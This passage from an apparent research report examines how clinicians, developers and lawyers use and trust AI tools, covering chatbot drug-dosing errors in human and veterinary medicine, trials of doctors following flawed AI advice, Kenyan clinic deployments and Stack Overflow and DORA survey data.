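These figures probably overstate the danger to patients whose doctors use AI. Doctors are likely to give more complete information than Reddit users do, and most of the models tested were small or old. Exceeding a label limit isn't always harmful either. The limit for one brand of paracetamol is 3,000 mg a day, well below the general maximum, so a model could fail a question by approving a dose that many doctors would accept. The study does show that a model can have the right numbers and still combine them wrongly.

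#### When there is no simple rule

Kidney failure makes dosing harder because the kidneys clear many drugs from the body. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free AI tools for antibiotic doses for three patients with kidney failure, an adult and two children on continuous kidney replacement therapy. Six investigators each put the cases to every tool between July and September 2025. They compared the answers with doses they had agreed on beforehand from the research literature and with Lexicomp, a drug reference that hospitals use.

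| Tool | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Answers that admitted uncertainty, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 9 |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 1 |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 18 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 0 |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 6 |

The two middle columns show why these doses are hard to check. OpenEvidence agreed with the literature much more often than with Lexicomp, so a doctor who checked its answers in her hospital's reference would sometimes have found a mismatch even when the investigators counted the AI as right. The dedicated medical tool did best here, but on only three cases. But among the 28 models Hou and colleagues tested, the medical ones did worse than the general ones on changed cases (38.3% against 45.5%), though the medical models were mostly small ones that any developer can download.

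One of Claude's answers contained two errors. For a two-year-old weighing 10 kg, it recommended 320 to 400 mg a day of the antibiotic meropenem, which is half the recommended amount or less. It then converted this to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram an hour instead of 1.3 to 1.7. A nurse who followed the daily total would have given too little, while one who followed the hourly rate would have given roughly three to five times the recommended amount. Checking the conversion would have caught the misplaced decimal point, but the child would still have received too low a dose.

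Asking the tool again isn't a reliable check either. In Hambrick and colleagues' study, when an investigator put the same question to the same tool three times, the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by an average of 50% with OpenEvidence and 469% with ChatGPT. A 469% difference means the highest dose was nearly six times the lowest. Each investigator repeated the questions on only one tool, so these averages come from few answers. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In Kousar and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6-terra gave the same answer 93.6% of the time but was right on just over half of the questions.

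#### Which mistakes could do harm

An error rate doesn't show how dangerous the errors are, but *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* assesses the two separately. It tested ChatGPT and Gemini on when patients should stop taking blood thinners before regional anaesthesia, an injection of anaesthetic near nerves or the spine. Stopping too late can cause severe bleeding. The correct times were published in a 2025 guideline, so the task was a lookup.

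The two models were about equally accurate, at 64% for ChatGPT and 62% for Gemini, but ChatGPT's failures were more dangerous. Its interval was too short in 20% of answers and never too long, and another 16% of answers gave no specific time. Gemini's interval was too short in 12% of answers and too long in 22%. More than half of ChatGPT's failures could have led to a procedure before the drug had cleared, compared with about a third of Gemini's.

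Some older results were alarming. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians found potentially life-threatening advice in 16.3% of their assessments of GPT-4 and 57.1% of those of Claude 2. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, cites a study in which GPT-4 got 83.77% of dose recommendations right. Models have mostly improved since then. In Hou and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4% overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.7%. But GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5, so a newer model isn't automatically safer with drugs. Since these tests, companies have released stronger models, which may well make fewer of these mistakes.

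### Paracetamol for a cat

The best-known veterinary example comes from Plumb's (2026), which sells a veterinary drug reference and so has a commercial interest in the result. Plumb's asked ChatGPT for a dose of paracetamol for a cat. ChatGPT gave one and worked through the calculation, although no dose is safe for cats.

Plumb's is not the only source on the drug's toxicity to cats. In the University of Illinois College of Veterinary Medicine's *Never Give Medications for People to Pets*, a vet explains that cats lack the main enzyme people use to break the drug down safely. Cats' bodies turn it into toxic products instead, and very small amounts can kill them.

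Plumb's reported four other problems:

- For sedating a ferret, ChatGPT suggested 5 to 20 micrograms of dexmedetomidine per kilogram, when the reference has 40 to 100. Its ketamine dose was too high, at 5 to 10 mg per kilogram instead of 3.
- For a cat with a flea allergy, it recommended prednisone, which cats don't reliably absorb or convert. They need prednisolone.
- For a cat weighing 8.2 kg, it calculated a dose of theophylline from the full weight. The dose should depend on lean weight and on whether the product is slow-release.
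- When the tester questioned its dose of cyclosporine for a cat, it raised the dose, although nothing about the cat had changed.

The examples are hard to generalise from. Plumb's chose them to promote its own product, and its article leaves out how many questions ChatGPT answered correctly and which version was used. There seems to be no published retest on newer models. A vet could repeat the question in a minute, but one correct refusal wouldn't prove much because ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question.

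The paracetamol error is also the one a vet is least likely to act on, because the danger to cats is so well known. A cat's owner is more likely to act on it. The ferret is a better example of what could go wrong in a clinic. Many vets rarely see ferrets and are less likely to know their doses by heart, which makes them more likely to ask a chatbot and less able to spot a mistake in its answer.

### Dosing errors without AI

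People also get doses wrong. The American Pharmacists Association's *Researchers identify high-risk medications and errors in veterinary care* describes a review of 1,031 incident reports from small and large animal services between July 2019 and March 2023. Of these reports, 66% concerned medication, and 51% of those, or about 350, involved a wrong dose.

The reports give only a rough sense of how common dosing errors are. The staff dispensed gabapentin, a painkiller, more than 10,000 times in the same period. The reported dosing errors equal about 3.5% of that number, so their share of all prescriptions must be lower. The models' error rates in the tests above are several times higher. The comparison is unfair to AI, though, because researchers design test questions to be difficult and staff report only the errors they notice.

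A fairer comparison gives people and models the same questions. *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Pharmacists in Prescription Review Tasks* (2025) did this with 18 models from late 2024 and early 2025, and the best ones matched or beat licensed pharmacists on some tasks. For some drug questions, a good model may therefore be as reliable as the colleague a doctor would otherwise consult, although the colleague is more likely to ask for missing details such as the patient's age.

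The vet or the pharmacist may also catch a chatbot's wrong answer before it reaches a patient. But a pharmacist who mostly fills human prescriptions may not recognise an unsafe dose for a cat, so the NABP webinar's presenters urge pharmacists to check a veterinary reference.

### Which lookups are low-stakes

The same question can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another, so "looking up a dose" has no single level of risk.

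| Lookup | Stakes | Checkability |
|---|---|---|
| Which tablet strengths Baytril comes in | Low | High: the label lists them |
| Baytril for a healthy adult dog | Fairly low: doubling 5 mg per kilogram gives a dose that dogs have received | High: the label has it |
| Baytril for a cat | High: an overdose can blind it | High, if the vet checks the dose per kilogram as well as the sum |
| When to stop a blood thinner before a spinal injection | High | High: there is a guideline |
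| An antibiotic for a toddler on a kidney machine | High | Low: references disagree and few studies exist |

Lookups in the first two rows are low-stakes, and clinicians can reasonably give them to a chatbot. The cat and blood thinner doses are higher-stakes but easy to check, so using a chatbot is safe if the clinician checks its answer against the label or guideline, but not if they only redo the multiplication. For the toddler, a clinician needs a specialist pharmacist or a kidney doctor, and measurements of the drug in the child's blood. The AI tools recommended those measurements in 98% of their answers, including the ones with the wrong dose.

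## Experiments on doctors who receive wrong AI advice

Doctors often accept wrong answers from AI, even on diagnosis and even after training in how the tools fail. They also reject many right answers. A doctor who says in a survey that she wouldn't trust AI with an important decision may still be swayed by its answer when she sees it. None of the trials below seems to have checked whether doctors who express that distrust act on it.

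### Skin specialists and a tool that cites its sources

The most detailed measurements come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The researchers used a larger share of diagnosis and treatment questions than the question bank they drew from contains.

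For each question, the doctor first chose an answer alone. She then saw the answer from an AI tool called CORA, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer. Finally, she kept her own answer or changed it. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can install on their own computers. Its mistakes were its own, not planted by the researchers, and the invitation to the study didn't mention these mistakes.

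The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 doctors, 37 did better with CORA's help, eight did the same and one did worse.

Chanda and colleagues then used two measures to separate good reliance from bad. Relative AI reliance is the percentage of the time that a doctor switched to the AI's answer when she was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the percentage of the time that she kept her own answer when she was first right and the AI was wrong. A doctor who always judged the AI's advice correctly would score 100% on both.

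Suppose a doctor gets 11 of her 16 questions right on her own. CORA is right on four of the five she missed, and she switches to its answer on three, so her relative AI reliance is 3 out of 4, or 75%. CORA is wrong on two of the 11 she got right, and she keeps her own answer on one, so her relative self-reliance is 1 out of 2, or 50%. Her total rises from 11 to 13. The other ten questions don't count towards either measure, because she and CORA were both right or both wrong.

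These are the results for all 46 doctors:

| | Doctor wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | Doctor right, AI wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thought at least one citation supported the AI | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| Doctor thought no citation supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Doctors were more than twice as likely to adopt correct advice when they thought a citation supported it. But they were also much worse at resisting wrong advice, and gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA's wrong answer seemed to have a source.

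The second result rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't vary the citations. Doctors already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read the passages more generously, so the citations may not have caused them to change their minds. Believing supported answers was also generally sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others.

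Still, the result is a reason to doubt that citations solve the problem. Tools built for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, also show their sources, and Bagla suggested that this was one reason the hospitalists in her survey preferred OpenEvidence. The dermatologists had to look at the passages before continuing, and the relevant sentences were highlighted. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and a doctor who has read it may feel that she has checked the answer.

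Doctors kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one, but gave up a right answer only 17 times when CORA was wrong. (In the other six harmful changes, CORA had agreed with the doctor's correct answer, so those weren't over-reliance.) Doctors who copied CORA every time would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the doctors did with its help. In this experiment, doctors lost more by doubting the AI than by believing it, although a less accurate tool would shift the balance.

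Because every doctor answered alone first, some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice. Answering first may also have protected them from wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A doctor on a busy ward who asks a chatbot before thinking the case through might therefore accept more wrong advice than these dermatologists did.

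### Trials that planted errors

CORA was seldom wrong when the doctor was right, so Chanda and colleagues had few of these cases, which are the most dangerous. Other researchers plant errors in the advice so that every doctor sees several.

The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could optionally consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to the trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be ones that trained doctors could identify, so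 accepting them fits the definition of over-reliance.

Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The flawed advice also lowered the share of cases in which a doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect the other three, doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each flawed case. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

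However, there was no group without AI, so the 14-point difference probably combines harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Correct advice probably raised the scores of the doctors who received it. A doctor in the other group who spotted and ignored every error would have had no useful help on three cases, and could have scored lower without being misled.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings as a remedy. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light that showed how reliable the recommendation was likely to be. Three other language models supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only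 the recommendations.

Doctors in both groups had learned in training that AI makes mistakes. The warnings also identified which answers to doubt. This matters because a doctor who doubts every answer equally will reject good advice along with bad. However, relying on the warnings means trusting three more AI models to judge the first one.

Experience protects doctors to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each scan, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

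| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists miscategorized more than half of the mammograms when the AI suggested the wrong category. Reading mammograms is a high-stakes task, since a wrong category can delay cancer treatment.

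Less experienced doctors have more to gain from AI and more to lose. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Explanations don't seem to solve the problem. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

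### The GPT-4 trials of 2024 and 2025

Two earlier trials gave doctors GPT-4 without planting errors in its advice. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the trials are now mainly of historical interest, but they remain the best record of doctors who had a chatbot and chose not to use it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American doctors on up to six difficult diagnostic cases in an hour. All of them could use their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had written carefully.

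The second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, covered decisions about patient care, such as which tests and treatments to choose. It had 92 doctors and five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone.

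Almost all of the doctors used the chatbot. Goh and colleagues had chat logs for 22 of the 25 doctors in their chatbot group, and all 22 had used it. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) later went through the logs of both trials case by case in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*. On four of the six diagnostic cases, one or two doctors worked without the chatbot. On each management case, two to five of the 42 doctors with surviving logs did so.

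Doctors skipped the chatbot slightly more often for management than for diagnosis. Siden and colleagues also interviewed 22 doctors who had worked on such cases with GPT-4. They generally disliked its answers on management, which they found too broad and poorly suited to a particular patient or hospital, and relied more on their own experience. This is the selective use that the paradox describes, but it applied to only a few doctors, and they complained that the answers weren't useful.

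Doctors who consulted a tool that scored 92% alone scored 76%. This gap may come from what they did with the tool's answers rather than from giving it too little information. When Siden and colleagues sorted the logs by how much of the case each doctor had typed or pasted in, doctors who pasted the whole case scored no higher than those who typed short queries.

In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) asked 12 clinicians to think aloud while working through complex cases. Seven of the clinicians could use a chatbot however they liked. They readily described the case to it, but then scanned its answer for one detail that confirmed what they thought and moved on. They used the chatbot to look things up even when the decision was difficult. This might still appear in a usage log or survey as help with a clinical decision.

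More recent trials have been more favorable to AI. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second opinion. Both approaches improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the doctors still didn't reliably do better than the AI alone.

### Clinics with real patients

The figures closest to everyday practice come from Kenya. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI tool used in sixteen clinics made recommendations that reviewers judged harmful in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to have adopted 25 of them fully and 42 partly, or 58% in total. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), which calls the recommendations actively harmful,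 reports that clinicians fully or partly adopted 59% of them. That figure seems to come from adding two rounded percentages.

The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who aren't doctors but can diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. Between July and September 2024, clinicians could click a button to send their notes on a patient to GPT-4o and get advice. They used it in 46.8% of consultations. Kenyan physicians later reviewed a random sample of consultations in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed kind of advice.

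The reviewers considered 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. Nearly half involved an unsuitable drug, and only six involved a wrong dose. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

Agweyu and colleagues emphasise that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The two percentages aren't comparable. When the researchers reviewed the major concerns, they found that many were judgement calls, and that in most the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, but has to change her plan to benefit from a correction. The 58% therefore probably includes many cases in which clinicians stuck to their own mistakes, and nobody can say how many of those mistakes they would have made without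 the AI.

Clinicians made no changes to their notes in response to the AI in 917 of the 1,469 encounters (62%). In 362 encounters, they continued with a risky plan after the AI had given them helpful advice. Their first notes raised a safety concern in 547 encounters, nearly five times the number in which the AI gave harmful advice.

In a parallel study, clinicians at Penda Health said they lost confidence in the tool when it suggested drugs that were unavailable or not part of the local protocol. Yet clinicians in the same workforce still sometimes followed its bad advice. No one linked individual clinicians' doubts to their decisions, so those who complained may have been the ones who ignored its advice.

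#### Later versions of the tool

Penda Health has since studied newer versions of the tool. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

In a later randomised trial, run in 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The tool now gave its advice automatically as clinicians wrote their notes. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it, with no clear difference after adjustment.

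The trial also recorded what clinicians did when the tool showed a red alert, its most serious warning. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe in 918 cases and unsafe to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Since the advice was usually safe, most of the unjustified responses were presumably failures to follow it fully.

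These clinicians had real patients and serious warnings, and they were more likely to under-rely on the AI than to over-rely on it. Distrust of AI on important decisions could explain this, but so could being busy, knowing that a suggested test isn't available, or being tired of alerts.

Health workers in Nigeria were more willing to change their plans. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, gave staff at two outpatient clinics feedback from a language model after they drafted a care plan for each patient. The staff then changed their prescriptions for over half of the patients and said they were very satisfied with the advice. Prescribing is a high-stakes task, so these workers let AI influence important decisions. Like the Kenyan clinical officers, they may have had few senior colleagues to ask.

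### Why the trials can't settle the question about distrust

Most of these trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that listens and makes suggestions during a simulated consultation, and points out that most randomised evidence comes from static text. A written case contains the relevant facts, whereas a doctor seeing a patient has to find them by asking questions and doing an examination. Trials with written cases also put nobody at risk, so they may not trigger distrust that depends on the stakes.

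The participants were also volunteers. Chanda and colleagues emailed doctors an invitation to evaluate an AI tool. Goh and colleagues recruited through email lists at two universities and a medical centre, and paid up to $200. The Pakistani doctors had chosen to spend 20 hours learning about AI. Doctors who don't want to use chatbots probably ignore such invitations, and their behaviour would be the most interesting here.

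Planted errors are far more frequent than real ones. Half of the cases in the two ChatGPT trials contained errors, compared with 7.8% of the Kenyan encounters and about one in eight of CORA's answers. Doctors may become suspicious after seeing several mistakes in an hour, but stop looking if they see one only every few weeks. They could therefore be more likely to follow any given error in practice than in the trials.

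None of the trials gave doctors the same question with more or less harm at stake. Comparing diagnosis with management in the GPT-4 trials doesn't show the effect of stakes, because both kinds of case were difficult and important, and different doctors took part. Researchers have varied the stakes in experiments with lay people, but lay people don't have a doctor's training or legal responsibilities. Without such a trial for doctors, we can't tell whether they resist wrong advice about a drug interaction less firmly than a wrong cancer diagnosis, as the adoption paradox predicts.

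#### Stated trust and reliance in the same doctors

A direct test of the paradox would ask doctors how much they trust AI on important decisions, show them wrong advice, and compare their stated trust with how they respond. None of these trials appears to have done this. Chanda and colleagues measured how doctors revised their answers, and contrast this with earlier work in which citations, even random ones, raised lay people's stated trust in AI answers. Their doctors did rate the citations, but judging that a passage supports an answer is different from trusting the tool that supplied it.

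A few studies measured something close to trust. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, clinicians worked through written cases with ChatGPT and then answered a survey. Of the participants, 90% thought such tools were likely to play a significant role in clinical decisions, but doctors could expect this without wanting it or trusting the tools. The Nigerian health workers' satisfaction is closer to trust, but people can be satisfied with advice that they check carefully. In the experiment in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, described earlier, people who trusted AI more in everyday life took its advice more often. The experiment didn't measure how far they trusted AI with a serious medical decision.

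The doctors who gave up correct answers for CORA's wrong ones could therefore include some who would have ticked "don't trust" on a questionnaire beforehand. If sceptical doctors gave up correct answers as often as enthusiastic ones, the distrust that surveys record would protect patients very little. If they gave up fewer but also rejected more good advice, their distrust would be real but would have a drawback. Researchers could distinguish these outcomes using Chanda and colleagues' two measures, with only one or two extra questions about trust at the start of the session.

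## The same question in software, law, research and journalism

Software developers, like clinicians, use AI constantly but trust it only under certain conditions. In a 2026 survey by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, nearly half of the developers trusted AI at work when they could easily verify the output, but only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. The comparison with lawyers, researchers and journalists is more tentative, because it rests on a court case and the nature of their tasks, not on surveys of their attitudes.

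### What Stack Overflow asked

Stack Overflow surveys developers every year. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and had 49,009 responses. The 2026 survey had 30,903.

Anyone can take the survey, which Stack Overflow promotes mainly on its own website, blog and email list. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, so the results may understate both use of AI and trust in it.

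Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) gives the wording of the question about use. From 2023 to 2025 it was "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026 it became a question about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", and respondents ticked the kinds they used. (Agents are AI programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as finding a bug, changing the code and running it again.)

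The trust question changed much more. In 2025 it was about the accuracy of AI output in general. In 2026 it was about how far respondents trusted what AI tools and agents produced for them at work, and most of the answer options included a condition.

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust AI | View AI tools favourably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | | |
| 2024 | 62% | 40% or 43% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 29% to 33% | 60% |
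| 2026 | New question | 87%, on a new scale | 62% |

Most of the figures for use and favourable views come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a fall in trust from 40% to 29%, while The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives a fall from 43% to 33%. The two may count different groups of respondents, but both show trust falling by about ten points in a year.

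Stack Overflow (2026) then reports that over 87% had some level of trust in 2026, "a huge increase" from 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 87% includes everyone who trusted AI only for low-risk tasks or when they could easily verify the output. A developer who said in 2025 that she distrusted AI's accuracy could have chosen one of those answers in 2026 without changing her mind. If we count only people who trusted it for "many tasks", whether or not those included important decisions, the 2026 figure is 23%, and trust appears to have fallen again.

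### Use rose while trust fell

Between 2024 and 2025, use of AI rose by 17 points even as the share of developers who distrusted its accuracy rose from 31% to 46%, according to Stack Overflow (2025).

Among individual developers, however, trust and use went together. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. The two findings are compatible if many people who took up AI in 2025 were less keen on it than earlier users. Each developer could also have lost some trust over the year. The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't follow the same people from one year to the next.

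About half of daily users (51%) did not say they trusted AI. Since 47.1% of respondents used it daily, roughly a quarter of the whole sample used it every day without saying they trusted it. Some of these people were neutral rather than distrustful. Most surveys of clinicians do not cross-tabulate use and trust. The survey of Chinese vets gave separate totals, so it could show only the minimum share of people who combined heavy use with a lack of trust.

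Students showed the same trend as working developers. Between 2024 and 2025, the share using AI rose from 63.0% to 73.3%, while the share with moderate or high trust in its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 37.4%. The share who thought well of AI's handling of complex work also fell, from 41.5% to 33.7%. Stack Overflow notes that adding a neutral option in 2025 shifted some of the answers about trust, so part of the fall in trust may be due to the change in the survey.

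#### Stakes or checkability

The 2026 trust question is unusually useful because its answers keep risk and ease of checking apart. In all, 14,304 people answered it.

| How far respondents trust AI's output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
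| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The second and third answers are close to the adoption paradox as Li and Lai describe it, and together they make up about a third of the total. Of the 11,527 developers who chose one of the three conditional answers, 60% chose the one about verification and 40% chose one of the two about stakes.

Respondents could pick only one answer, so a developer who cares about both had to decide which mattered more. The first answer also doesn't show whether she trusts AI with important decisions, which she might if she can test the result. Stack Overflow's summary describes the 48% as people who trust AI only on tasks that are "low risk, easily verifiable", although the answer they chose doesn't mention risk.

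Fewer than half of the survey's respondents answered this question, and they reported attitudes rather than behavior. A developer who trusts AI "when I can easily verify the output" may not verify it. Some apparently do, since 16% told Stack Overflow they were visiting the site more to check the source of AI answers.

Ease of checking also can't fully explain differences in trust. Developers in India and Germany can run the same code and see the same error message, but 56% of Indian respondents trusted AI tools in 2025, compared with only 22% of German respondents. Experienced developers, who should be the best at spotting a bad answer, were the most sceptical. They may have seen more failures, or may give AI harder work.

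### A second "trust paradox"

Google Cloud's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that 90% used AI at work and 65% were "heavily relying" on it, but only 24% trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal". Salva, a product manager at Google, calls this a "trust paradox".

Comparing the answers side by side mostly removes the paradox. DORA's *Survey Questions* includes one question about how much respondents had relied on AI at work and another about how much they had trusted the quality of AI-generated output. Both covered the previous three months and had five possible answers, worded almost identically in the two questions.

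| Answer | Relied on AI | Trusted its output |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 8% | 4% |
| A lot | 20% | 20% |
| A moderate amount (reliance) or somewhat (trust) | 37% | 46% |
| A little or not at all | 35% | 30% |

The 65% who relied "heavily" on AI include the 37% who chose the middle answer, but the 24% who trusted AI exclude everyone who chose the middle answer. When counted the same way, reliance and trust differ by no more than five points. Reliance is 65% and trust is 70% if the middle answer is included, and they are 28% and 24% if only the top two answers are counted.

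The totals also don't show that anyone relied on a tool they distrusted. The 65% who relied on AI at least moderately and the 30% who trusted it little or not at all add up to 95%, so the two groups may not overlap. But if the same people answered the questions about use and trust, at least 20% of respondents used AI while trusting it little or not at all. Respondents estimated their own reliance, and their estimates may reflect how often they turned to AI more than how often they acted on its answers unchecked.

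DORA asked about reliance on AI for more than two dozen separate tasks, from calendar management to security analysis, but asked about trust only once, for AI output in general. Like most surveys of doctors, the survey can therefore show which tasks people give to AI, but not whether they trust it less for the tasks they do themselves.

The DORA and Stack Overflow surveys also show opposite trends in trust. According to TechTarget, the share of DORA's respondents with little or no trust in AI fell from 39.2% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while use rose from 76% to 90%. In Stack Overflow's survey, distrust rose by 15 points in the same period.

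Part of the disagreement may come from the questions. An earlier DORA questionnaire asked about trust in AI-generated code, whereas the 2025 one asked about AI output of any kind, which would include emails and meeting notes. The samples also differ, as do the sponsors' interests. Google, which sponsors DORA, sells AI models. Stack Overflow has lost visitors to chatbots and promotes itself as a source of human-verified knowledge, so it benefits from a loss of trust in AI. Neither interest proves that the figures are wrong, but readers who saw only one survey would reach confident and opposite conclusions about whether familiarity breeds trust, depending on which one they saw.

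### What developers keep from AI

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, according to CIO Dive, developers were most resistant to using AI for "high-responsibility tasks, such as deployment, monitoring and project planning". About three-quarters did not plan to use it for deployment (releasing software to users) or monitoring, and more than two-thirds did not plan to use it for project planning.

The 2026 results are similar, although the question was different. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers working with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Of those who used coding assistants or agents, 73% used them daily.

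Using AI to write code while leaving deployment decisions to people resembles the adoption paradox, but the two tasks differ in how many checks follow them. Both affect the same live system, and a faulty payment function does the same damage whoever releases it. New code usually goes through automated tests and a colleague's review before release, whereas a mistake during deployment reaches users at once. The dose question is similar to writing code, because after a vet looks up a dose, the vet can still catch an error by reading the label, or the pharmacist can catch it, before the animal is treated.

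Other explanations fit too. Employers often restrict access to live systems, so some developers may not be allowed to connect an AI tool to them. Many developers don't deploy software at all, so they won't report using AI for it, just as a nurse may have no use for AI in choosing a treatment.

A developer working on familiar code can judge whether a suggested change fits. Clinicians who ask OpenEvidence about specialties other than their own take a bigger risk, because they are less able to check the answer.

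Developers were also wary of giving up oversight altogether. In 2025, nearly 77% said that "vibe coding", or generating software by prompting a language model, was not part of their professional work. Such figures go out of date quickly, as the share using agents rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow poll in April 2026.

The much-quoted figure from Stack Overflow's 2025 announcement, that 75.3% of users "don't trust AI answers", is weaker evidence of general distrust than it looks. The question asked developers to imagine a future in which AI could do most coding tasks, and to say when they would still want help from a person. Most chose the occasions when they didn't trust AI's answer. Someone who expects that to happen only twice a year could have chosen the same option.

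### Lawyers and the citations nobody looked up

Lawyers have filed documents that cite cases invented by AI, even though citations should be ideal to ask a chatbot for because they are easy to check. A citation names a court, a year and a volume, so anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute whether the case exists.

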